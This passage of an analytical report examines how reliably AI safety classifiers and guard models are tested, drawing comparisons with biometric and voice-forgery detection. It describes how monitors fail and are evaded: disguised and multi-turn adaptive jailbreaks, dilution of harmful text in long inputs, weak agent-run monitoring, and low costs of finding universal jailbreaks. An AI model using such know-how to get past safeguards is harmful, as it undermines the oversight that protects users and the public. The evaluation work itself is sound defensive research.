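| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The interval for the final system covers most of the interval for the first generation. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so a direct comparison is better. Together, the two systems had 14 vulnerabilities, and the final system received 22% of the attempts. If both were equally robust, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the final system, and there would have been about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 there. The data are compatible with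 anything from a reduction of more than 99% to an increase of 80% in the rate of vulnerabilities per attempt.

The evidence for the second generation as a whole is somewhat better. Its three systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and if they were no more robust than the first generation, a result at least that good would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. Reading the request and the answer together therefore plausibly helped. We can't tell from these results whether the final system is more robust than the cascade. More testing could have given a clearer answer. If red-teamers had made 695,000 attempts on the final system and kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four, and chance would have been unlikely to explain the difference from 13.

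The intervals also don't account for differences between the campaigns. For the cascade and the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made attacks more effective, in which case the raw figures understate the improvement. But the new reward scheme also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting a strategy that worked on six of the eight. The number of red-teaming attempts is also an estimate. It counts only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people seemed to be using the free access for other purposes.

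Another result from the same work is statistically much firmer. On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. That is about 100 failures, well above the minimum set by the rule of 30. But the attackers wrote those prompts for other classifiers, so the 1.4% is a fairly precise estimate of how often the probe misses attacks that weren't aimed at it, which are easier to catch.

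### Why attempts are not independent trials

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, call the rules of three and of 30 over-optimistic for this reason. Ten samples from each of 100 people provide less information than one sample from each of 1,000, because a person who is hard to recognise once will probably be hard to recognise again. They conclude that the number of people matters more than the number of attempts.

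Red-teaming attempts are much further from independent because the attackers learn. A red-teamer tries a disguise, sees what the classifier blocks and changes the next attempt. Most of the 198,000 attempts on the final system were presumably steps in searches like this, and the one search that succeeded took 30 hours. A high-risk vulnerability works on most of the questions, so someone who knows it can expect to succeed most of the time until the developer fixes it. The figure of 1 in 198,000 therefore measures how much searching a particular group of people needed to find a weakness, not the chance that the next attack will work. A more skilled group may find more weaknesses, as the outside experts who attacked the cascade did.

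Counting people instead of attempts gives a more useful limit. About 183 people actively attacked Anthropic's first prototype, and none got adequate answers to all ten questions. If they worked separately, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/183, or 1.6%, on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort. At that limit, 16 of 1,000 such attackers would succeed, and a single success could be enough if the attacker shares the method.

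The FIDO Alliance uses a procedure called bootstrapping for the same problem in biometrics. The laboratory draws people at random from its test group, allowing repeats, until it has a new group of the same size. It then draws from each person's trials in the same way and recalculates the error rate. After at least 1,000 rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the error rate depends on who took part. Anthropic could do this with its red-teamers. If one person had found all 13 vulnerabilities in the first-generation system, about 37% of the redrawn groups would leave that person out and contain no vulnerabilities. The resulting interval would be far wider than the Poisson interval. If 13 people had found one each, the two intervals would be similar. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people found the vulnerabilities.

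### Errors by type of attack

An average over many attacks can hide one that usually works. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023), the international standard for testing detectors of forged biometrics, testers group forgeries by production method into "species" and calculate a separate error rate for each. A printed photograph of a face and a video replayed on a screen would be different species.

FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) bases certification on these separate rates. For systems that check a face against an identity document, the laboratory tests 14 species of forgery. The system may accept at most 7% of any one species and 4% of all forgeries overall. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 attempts with each species, and the system blocks everything except half the attempts with one kind of mask. It accepts 50 of the 1,400 forgeries, or 3.6%, which is within the overall limit, but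 it fails certification because it accepts 50% of the attempts with that mask. Without the separate limit, the system would pass, and any attacker who discovered the weakness would use the mask every time.

The FIDO rules became stricter on this point. A draft from January 2018 required an error rate under 20% for most species but allowed up to 50% for the rest. By 2021, every species had to meet the same limit.

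Reporting by type makes a test more demanding, because each type has fewer trials. If a tester divides 300 attempts among 14 types, each gets about 21, and a perfect score on 21 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 13%. Pooling all 300 attempts lowers that limit to 1%, but only for attackers who choose among the types in the same proportions as the tester, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

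Neither Cunningham and colleagues' paper nor OpenAI's two voice-model cards give error rates by type of attack. Cunningham and colleagues describe two types that worked against the first generation, but they pool all attempts when they calculate the vulnerability rate. For GPT-4o's voice classifier, OpenAI reports English separately but groups many other languages together, so poor performance in one of them could go unnoticed. For GPT-Live, OpenAI breaks results down by subject, such as self-harm or hate, so readers can't tell which methods of attack work best.

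Google's study of probes for cyberattack requests comes closest to the biometric practice, because it gives separate miss rates for publicly known jailbreaks, disguised requests and other kinds of attack. It was a research paper, but a developer could use the same format in a safeguard report. Publishing results for each type could show attackers which attacks are most likely to succeed, and that is a fair reason to keep the categories broad. But Cunningham and colleagues had already described their two kinds of attack with examples, so adding the number of attempts and successes for each would have told attackers little more.

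### Errors by person

People differ as much as attacks do. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (1998), Doddington, Liggett and colleagues looked for such differences in that year's NIST speaker evaluation. They used "sheep" for speakers whom a system handles normally. Goats are speakers it often fails to recognise, so they account for many of the false rejects. Lambs are easy to impersonate and wolves are easily mistaken for other speakers, so both contribute more than their share of false accepts.

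To avoid measuring differences between telephones, they used only recordings of women made with one type of microphone. The scores varied between speakers far more than chance would explain, for goats, lambs and wolves alike. In a group of 39 speakers, the most goat-like quarter accounted for 75% of the false rejects.

The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The group had at most about 420 genuine trials, and the researchers had set the threshold for a 1% false-reject rate, so there would have been only about four false rejects, and 75% would mean three of them. The researchers had also ranked the speakers using scores from the same trials. The evidence that goats exist is much stronger because it uses every score rather than a few errors. Doddington and colleagues doubt that the animals are distinct types of speaker and think it more likely that speakers vary along a continuum.

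They also cite an earlier analysis of the 1997 evaluation, in which the false-accept rate changed by a factor of nine depending on which speakers the researchers happened to select, while the false-reject rate stayed the same. A test on one small group of people can therefore give a very misleading error rate even if it includes thousands of trials.

Output classifiers are likely to wrongly block some legitimate users, such as chemists and security analysts, more often than others, and unusually skilled attackers are more likely to get past them. Two or three of the hundreds of participants in a bounty programme may produce most of its findings, so the result can depend on whether those few signed up.

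None of the three documents reports errors by person, though the paper on Anthropic's first-generation classifiers combines each red-teamer's reports and gives the best individual result. For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues give the hours spent on the vulnerabilities that red-teamers found. They don't say how the attempts or hours were spread among participants, so a reader can't tell whether the 198,000 attempts came from a hundred serious attackers or five.

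## Do classifiers hold up on material unlike their training data?

A test's error rates apply only to material like the test material, however many trials the test includes. A detector in use soon receives different material, such as recordings from a new microphone, speech in another language or a kind of request that its developers never considered. This difference is called distribution shift, and speech researchers have measured its effect by testing strong detectors on other people's recordings.

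After the ASVspoof 5 challenge, Wang and colleagues invited the five best teams in the open condition to take part in such a test. All but the winner, T45, accepted. The four teams ran their challenge systems on samples from ASVspoof 5, three earlier editions, and In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech by 58 celebrities and politicians from social networks and video sites. The table gives equal error rates. "Logical access" is the organisers' term for synthesised or converted speech fed directly into the system, without a loudspeaker and microphone.

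| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

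Outside ASVspoof 5, 19 of the 20 error rates are above 10%. Every system did at least twice as badly on the 2015 forgeries as on those from 2024, though the older ones were presumably cruder. T43 was the worst of the four systems on the 2019 recordings and the best on In-the-Wild, so a good result on one collection is weak evidence of a good result on another. These figures also overstate how well the systems would work in practice, because a bank would have to set its threshold beforehand.

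The ASVspoof 5 test contained only attacks that were missing from the training data, and the four systems handled those. But the genuine speech in training and test came from the same audiobook project, whereas in the other collections the speakers, rooms, microphones and processing all changed along with the attacks. A test that holds back only some attack methods is therefore much easier than one that holds back a whole collection.

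Wang and colleagues then asked whether more varied training would help. They trained one detector, built on a large pretrained speech model, on every combination of three ASVspoof training sets and tested each version on 14 collections. These are some of the equal error rates.

| Training data | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | Codecfake | Sonar | All 14 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12.3% | 19.6% | 36.5% | 19.2% | 26.0% |
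| 2019 | 10.7% | 10.9% | 34.1% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 2.5% | 10.6% | 21.7% | 25.6% | 15.2% |
| 2015 and 2019 | 10.9% | 13.5% | 35.3% | 37.5% | 23.2% |
| 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | 2.0% | 12.2% | 25.9% | 15.5% | 12.7% |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 2.5% | 9.1% | 24.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| All three | 3.1% | 11.7% | 25.1% | 25.6% | 14.1% |

Training that included ASVspoof 5, the newest and most varied of the three sets, gave the best result on every collection. Adding the 2015 data reduced the pooled error rate from 15.2% to 12.7%, but adding the 2019 data as well raised it again. On Sonar, training on the 2015 and 2019 sets together gave worse results than training on either alone. No mixture reduced the error rate on Codecfake below 21.7%. A developer who had tested only on In-the-Wild would have seen an error rate of 2% and might have wrongly concluded that the classifier was reliable on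 new material.

### What the detectors had learned

A detector learns whatever separates genuine from forged examples in its training data, even if it has nothing to do with forgery. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller et al., 2021) reports that genuine recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 data tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than forged ones. A classifier given only the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate of about 15%. When the researchers trimmed the silences and retrained an established type of detector, its error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Part of the detector's original accuracy therefore came from silence, a cue that any telephone app that trims pauses would spoil.

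Müller and colleagues gave a broader warning a year later in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), for which they collected the In-the-Wild recordings. They rebuilt a range of published detectors, tested them all the same way, and found that error rates could be many times higher on the new recordings than on ASVspoof data. They suspected that researchers had fitted their detectors too closely to ASVspoof, the standard benchmark. The best detectors now do far better on In-the-Wild, but the results for the four ASVspoof 5 teams follow the same pattern.

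Detectors can also become too specialised in recent forgeries. In the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, where teams could train only on the supplied data, the hardest of the 16 attacks was A19, which used MaryTTS, an old kind of synthesiser that joins short pieces of recorded speech. Two of the newest attacks, which clone a voice from a brief sample, were the easiest. A19 was probably hard to detect because its pieces are real speech and lack the traces that neural synthesis leaves. In the open condition, where teams could use large pretrained models, A19 was among the easiest attacks, and the hardest was the voice-cloning system YourTTS. How hard an attack is to detect therefore depends on the detector's training as much as on the quality of the forgery, so testers can't drop old methods on the assumption that newer ones are harder.

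The detectors did worst on recordings processed with Encodec, alone or combined with MP3. Encodec is a neural network that compresses sound and then regenerates it, and some of both the genuine and the forged test recordings had passed through it. On this material, the best system in the closed condition had a minimum detection cost of 0.35 and the runner-up 0.55, on a scale where accepting everything scores 1. Pretrained models reduced the median for the better half of the teams to 0.26, still higher than for other kinds of compression.

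The challenge counts a recording as forged if speech synthesis or voice conversion produced it, so a customer's own voice is still genuine after Encodec, even though a neural network has regenerated the sound. Wang and colleagues note that neural speech enhancement, which cleans up noisy recordings, may leave similar marks, and that these marks may no longer be reliable evidence of forgery. If telephone networks adopt these tools, a detector that looks for traces of a neural network will start rejecting real customers, even if forgers don't change their methods. Better detection of the same traces would make this worse, because the bank wants to know whether its customer spoke the words, and the traces show only that a network processed the sound.

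What counts as harmful text also changes, usually because a developer changes its rules. For example, after Anthropic loosened its biology rules in August 2026, answers that its old classifier had correctly blocked became false rejects. Text also has a version of the silence problem.

### Guard models on unfamiliar requests

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the speech experiment. Fomin collected 105,000 requests from 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary text, and trained probes on the activations of four language models. In the usual test, the training and test examples came from the same datasets. For a stricter test, Fomin left one whole dataset out of training, tested the probes on it, and repeated this for each dataset.

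In the usual test, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an area under the curve of 0.996, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. In the stricter test it was 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the area fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of ordinary business emails from Enron after training on similar emails and 17.4% after training without them. The higher rate would make a blocking classifier unusable for anyone who handles a lot of email.

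Fomin traced part of the problem to the way researchers assemble benchmarks. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a probe could classify requests from those datasets correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified which dataset a request came from with 96.6% accuracy, using the model's internal features. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the Llama classifier, 14 became much less useful when a particular dataset was missing. But deleting those 14 changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts explain the whole gap.

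These probes scored requests, not outputs. The guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) also scored requests, consisting of 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but reached only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B started much lower and fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

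Some of the drops partly reflect a change in the mix of prompts. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 60% of the public ones, so a lenient guard model would lose accuracy even if the new prompts were no harder. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 22% of harmful prompts overall and passed 97% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would have scored about 27% on the new mix, close to the 25% it did score, down from 51% on the public prompts. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 83%, so the change in mix doesn't explain its collapse. But Young had written the new prompts to be difficult, presenting harmful aims as business or research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. Young suspects that some guard models had trained on the public benchmarks but couldn't prove it.

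Young also found that in 13.6% of its responses, Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the request instead of classifying it, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. An ordinary accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this failure. Both models are chat models retrained as classifiers, and unfamiliar wording apparently made them respond as chat models again. A safeguard that displayed such a response would itself produce harmful content.

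Classifiers can sometimes handle topics missing from their training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier trained without certain topics. It recognised harmful requests on three of the four missing topics about as well as it did after full training. Its score fell noticeably only on copyright violations, to 62.2%. However, the new topics came from the same dataset as the old ones, so the style of the requests stayed the same. This matches the speech results, in which detectors handled new attacks better than new collections.

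### Specialised detectors against general models

If narrow training is the problem, a general-purpose language model might do better than a purpose-built detector. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested this with BELLS, a benchmark of 990 direct requests, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and over 5,000 versions of them rewritten as jailbreaks. They ran five commercial or open-source detectors and six general models. They asked the general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

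All six general models beat all five specialised detectors on the overall score. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best specialised system, NeMo, scored 0.820, and it was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. Half of the score depends on not flagging harmless requests, so a detector that flagged nothing would get 0.5, which makes the gap wider than it looks.

LLM Guard caught about 80% of harmful requests inside jailbreaks but almost none of those that asked for the same things directly. A companion post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that some detectors flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They had learned to recognise the template itself. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were built to detect jailbreaks, so direct requests lay outside their stated purpose, but a company that used either as its only filter would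 still have been exposed to them. GPT-4 had weak spots too, catching only 30% of harmful requests for expert advice.

BELLS, which Mariaccia and colleagues ran in early 2025, tested only requests. Its successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), covers outputs and reaches a different conclusion. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including newer guard models and general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On harmful content, the best specialised systems now matched the best general ones, detecting 93% to 96% of it with similarly few false alarms, and the typical specialised system was about five times as fast. General models still had higher median detection on three of four jailbreak datasets. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

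For the output test, Waibl and colleagues used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers, all from one uncensored model. They had a second model rewrite every answer so that detectors couldn't rely on the first model's style, as they could on silence in speech. They also left out borderline cases, so the 93% to 96% applies to plainly harmful text and probably overstates what the same systems would catch in dual-use chemistry or security work. Neither benchmark could include Anthropic's classifiers, because outsiders can't run them separately.

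### Other languages, long texts and agents

Most guard models are trained on short English text. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on conversations in English and ten African languages. They collected questions from 155 experts, such as doctors, teachers and lawyers, and used language models to write rules for each question and conversations that obeyed or broke those rules. When the conversations were in African languages instead of English and the rules stayed in English, Qwen3Guard's F1 score fell from 63.7% to 30.3% and NeMoGuard's from 36.9% to 1.8%. Some of the decline may be due to translation, because the African-language versions came from Google Translate, although the researchers discarded poor translations.

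Performance doesn't always drop sharply. In *CREST* (2025), a guard model's F1 score in less common languages it had not trained on was close to its score in the languages it had trained on. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026), trained on English and ten Indian languages, averaged 0.884 on answers in the Indian languages and 0.894 on those in English. A change of language is easier to prepare for than most shifts, since a developer can list the languages in advance and translate the training data.

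Classifiers can miss a harmful passage in a long text that they would catch in a short one. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful samples in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models and settings. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful samples caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, and WildGuard's share fell from 86% to 0.1%. The share of safe samples passed barely changed on average.

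To test whether length itself caused the loss, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% in the Wikipedia test, so most of the loss came from dilution. Inside six of the models, attention on the harmful passage (the weight it receives when the model classifies the text) dropped by a factor of three to five. This matters for output classifiers because current models can produce very long answers and chains of reasoning.

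Splitting a long text into chunks and scoring each one means that any harmful material makes up a larger share of what the classifier scores. With chunk sizes suited to the text's length, this improved the average result of six guard models by 22% across five benchmarks, without retraining. But each chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of chunks independently, it would have a 12% chance of stopping a harmless 32,000-word text split into 250-word chunks.

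The largest failures occur with agents, where the harm may lie in a series of actions rather than in any one passage. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 simulated records of agents using tools, 497 of them unsafe. The right-hand column is calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

| Detector | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.4% | under 1% |
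| Llama Guard 3 | 3.8% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30.9% | about 17% |
| ShieldAgent | 81.4% | about 58% |
| AgentDoG | 88.9% | about 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | about 40% |

Qwen3Guard, a leading guard model for ordinary conversations, caught two of 497 unsafe agent runs. ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, which were built for agents, caught most of them but also flagged more than half of the safe runs. AgentDoG also had an advantage because some of the researchers who built it also built the test. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but it flagged 40% of the safe runs, which is too much legitimate work for a company to block.

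*ASEval* (2026) reports similar results from guard models that monitored two agents turn by turn. Qwen3Guard detected 3.3% to 17.8% of harmful runs, and Llama Guard 3 detected 2.7% to 5.6%. Some correct flags came too late to stop the harmful action.

### Which remedies work

Large pretrained models gave the biggest improvement in speech. They cut the best equal error rate in ASVspoof 5 from 8.6% to 2.6% and narrowed the gaps between kinds of attack. But all four systems in the cross-dataset test also used pretrained models. Broad pretraining improves a detector almost everywhere, but the detector's score on one collection still isn't a good guide to its score on another.

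Wider training data helps most when it covers the change that occurs, as with IndicGuard's languages. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to formats. They had a model rewrite 1,000 safety cases as conversations, agent records and exchanges between several agents. They then retrained a small Qwen3Guard model to give all versions of a case similar internal representations. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules, its F1 score rose by an average of 45 points, and its performance on ordinary requests and answers hardly changed.

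That gain is weaker evidence than it looks. On ATBench, F1 rose from 9.8% to 66.4%, but a detector that flagged every run would also score 66.4%, because half of the runs are unsafe. The retrained model no longer missed nearly all the unsafe runs, but its F1 score doesn't show that it could tell them from safe ones. The other evidence is stronger. Without the step that brings versions of a case together, the average score on the three benchmarks was about 20 points lower. The retrained model's expected calibration error was on average 35 points lower than that of the Qwen3Guard model it started from. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the method carries over to new subjects or tools.

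More training data doesn't always help, as the ASVspoof mixtures showed. Wang and colleagues cite work in which detectors trained on a carefully chosen part of a speech dataset performed as well as or better than detectors trained on all of it, and did better on new attacks. Statistical corrections have helped less. Fomin tried seven methods meant to stop a classifier from relying on the source of its data, and the best raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 points. One method removed the signals that identified each dataset, but this lowered accuracy overall because those signals overlapped with the ones that identified attacks.

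A developer can also retrain a classifier as people discover its mistakes. Anthropic did this twice with Fable 5, once to block a reported bypass, which increased false rejects, and once to reduce false rejects in biology. Live traffic provides many harmless examples, including odd ones that nobody would have invented, and users complain when a classifier blocks them. Missed harm is rare in traffic and nobody reports it, so retraining on traffic alone should correct false rejects faster than false accepts. This could make a classifier steadily more lenient unless red-teamers keep supplying new attacks.

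Some newer guard models read a written policy along with the text, so a developer can change the definition of harm without retraining. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, was the most robust model in the test of long texts, losing 15 points compared with an average loss of 50. In *UbuntuGuard*, its F1 score was 97.3% in English, 84.9% when only the conversation was in an African language, and 78.3% when the policy was too. A larger version fell from 95.1% to 52.0% when both the conversation and the policy were translated.

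Reading a policy doesn't make a detector reliable on formats it wasn't trained on either. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.6% on the benchmark its developers built for policy violations, but 7.1% on ATBench. In *UbuntuGuard*, several general models followed the written policies at least as well as the specialised guards. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 98.4% in English and 80.6% when everything was in an African language, which was the best score of all 15 models in that setting.

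## What happens when someone tries to defeat the classifier?

A new language or format makes a detector fail by accident. An attacker looks for failures on purpose, so an error rate averaged over ordinary cases is a poor guide to how an attack will end. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting past a classifier. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

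If the classifier misses 1% of harmful answers, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% raises the number needed for a 95% chance to about 3,000. Most people would give up before then, but a program can make 3,000 attempts overnight.

The formula still overstates the protection a classifier gives, because it treats every success as luck. Two classifiers might each miss 1% of harmful answers, one at random and the other only when the answer is in one particular disguise out of 100, which it always misses. An attacker who wants 50 harmful answers needs about 5,000 attempts against the random classifier, because one success doesn't make the next any easier. Against the other, the attacker finds the right disguise after about 50 attempts on average and then succeeds every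 time, so 50 answers take about 100 attempts. Another attacker who is told the disguise needs only 50. A test that picked disguises at random would give both classifiers the same score.

Real classifiers seem to be closer to the patchy kind, since each high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's classifiers worked on most of the forbidden questions.

### Forgeries built to mislead a detector

Seven of the 16 attacks in ASVspoof 5 were built to mislead detectors. For some of them, the organisers also included the same kind of forged speech without the added distortion, so Wang and colleagues could see how much difference the distortion made.

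In the closed condition, where teams could train only on the supplied data, distortion aimed at countermeasures substantially raised the detection cost for one kind of cloned speech. Distortion aimed at verification systems did less damage to countermeasures, as expected. It did more damage to complete verification systems, raising the median cost among the better half of entries by over 0.1, on a scale where accepting everyone scores 1. But the best countermeasure in the closed condition detected two of the distorted forgeries more easily than the undistorted versions, perhaps because the distortion left traces.

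In the open condition, large pretrained speech models lowered detection costs for every kind of attack and narrowed the gap between distorted and ordinary forgeries, although distorted ones were generally still harder to detect. For complete verification systems, the best detection cost fell from 0.28 to 0.07. In both conditions, the hardest single attack for countermeasures was an ordinary synthesiser with no added distortion. A forger would therefore have gained more from choosing the right synthesiser than from trying to mislead the detector directly.

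Wang and colleagues conclude that many systems perform well but get worse under adversarial attack. In the closed condition, the order of the top three systems sometimes reversed between attacks, so the system with the best average may not be the best against the attack a forger chooses.

The test also left out the most dangerous kind of opponent, a forger who can query the bank's own system and might do considerably better. The contributors who made the forgeries adjusted them against stand-in detectors and never had access to the competing systems, so the results measure how well a distortion carries over to an unfamiliar detector.

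### NIST's rule against voice

The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) states that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used" for authentication, which means checking that a returning user is the account holder. It allows faces, fingerprints and irises, but only together with a physical device that the user possesses.

The guidelines give no separate reason for excluding voice, but their general reasons for limiting biometrics fit it well. Biometric traits aren't secrets, since people can often obtain someone else's online. The usual false-accept rate, which NIST requires to be 1 in 10,000 or better, also doesn't account for active impersonation.

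NIST also limits repeated attempts. A system that detects forgeries may allow ten failures in a row before it must make users wait at least 30 seconds between attempts, and 100 before it must disable biometric login. An ordinary impostor with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would have only about a 1% chance of getting in within 100 attempts. NIST recommends that systems accept fewer than 7% of forgeries. At 7%, if attempts were independent, a forger would have a 52% chance of getting in within ten attempts and would almost certainly get in within 100. The limit works against guessing but only slows a competent forger, which is one reason to require the physical device as well.

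NIST's rule is a striking judgement from the organisation that has tested speaker verification the longest, though it doesn't measure any particular voice detector or bind private banks. An output classifier has no equivalent of the physical device to fall back on, unless the developer has verified the user's identity.

### Published jailbreaks against complete systems

Researchers often test a new jailbreak on a model with no filter around it, which makes the jailbreak look more dangerous than it would be in a commercial product. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten published jailbreak methods on seven language models with filters in place. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. Five of the six filters checked both the request and the answer, and GradSafe checked only the request.

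At least one filter could detect nearly every method, but this is less reassuring because one of the six filters, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless request. The last column below shows how often one disguise method, used on GPT-4o, evaded each filter.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Disguised attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 41% |
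| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 13% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 100% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 99% | 14% | 2% |

GradSafe caught almost every plain request but none of the disguised ones, while InjecGuard caught every disguised request but missed half of the plain ones. Someone who knew which filter was in place would disguise requests to get past GradSafe and ask plainly to get past InjecGuard. If a request got through, only the model's own refusal could stop it.

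The best protection came from o3, a general reasoning model, which missed under 5% of attempts in most cases. It also flagged 14% of the harmless requests. These were deliberately close to harmful ones, so the rate should be much lower on ordinary traffic. The misses in the last column include attempts that the generative model refused anyway, so they overstate how much harmful material would have reached the user.

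Xin and colleagues point out that most of these methods were not designed to get past a filter, and that their budget ruled out large numbers of attempts. Their results are good evidence that a filter stops jailbreaks copied from the research literature, but much weaker evidence that it would stop someone who knows the filter is there and has time to work on it.

An earlier comparison included attacks that adapt to the defence. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 configurations of external safeguards on Llama 3 8B, using nine kinds of jailbreak. Without a safeguard, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. The best configuration reduced this to 13.5%. It used GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning about each request before giving a verdict. A version that checked Llama's answers instead of the requests reduced the rate to 14.1%.

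One attack, which runs over several conversation turns and adapts to what happens, accounts for most of the remaining successes. It succeeded 91% of the time with no safeguard and 92% of the time against GuardReasoner, which cut the average success rate of the other eight attacks from 15.2% to 3.7%. Across all 13 configurations, the multi-turn attack's success rate ranged from 64% to 97%.

The attack seems to have succeeded because it both adapted and spread the request over several turns, although a single attack tested on 100 requests is too little evidence to establish the reason. Neither tactic was enough by itself. Another adaptive attack's success rate fell from 49% to 1% against GuardReasoner, and the rate for a fixed set of multi-turn conversations fell from 22.7% to 14.3%. The safeguards were also research tools protecting a small model, and the systems that large companies run have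 more resources behind them.

### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

Testing every defence against the same fixed list of attacks makes the results easy to compare. But the attacks are usually public, so a developer may have trained the filter on them, and they were often designed for a different target. When the filter blocks an attack, the tester records a success and moves on, whereas a real attacker would change the attack and try again. The final score is also an average, which can hide one method that gets through every time.

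Once a developer has repaired the failures on a list, rerunning it is even less informative about new attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that repairs still worked, and running new rounds with the company's latest automated attackers. Only the new rounds can reveal weaknesses that nobody had found before. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

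According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's testers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, and a program recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts. The testers then estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the attacks, FAR.AI estimated the cost at over $14,000.

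FAR.AI calls its result a lower bound because the toolkit contains only some of the existing attacks and the headline prices assume a low-effort attacker. Real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

The two kinds of test can give very different results, as they did for GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about before release, so FAR.AI probably tested a stronger system than the institute did. Still, the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar methods. OpenAI also ran its own automated search, which used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years of work for a single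 chip.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has the longest public record of trying to defeat commercial safeguards from outside. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. In the best case, the expert time needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models released six months apart, a factor of about 40. The testers defeated the earlier model with a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the later one.

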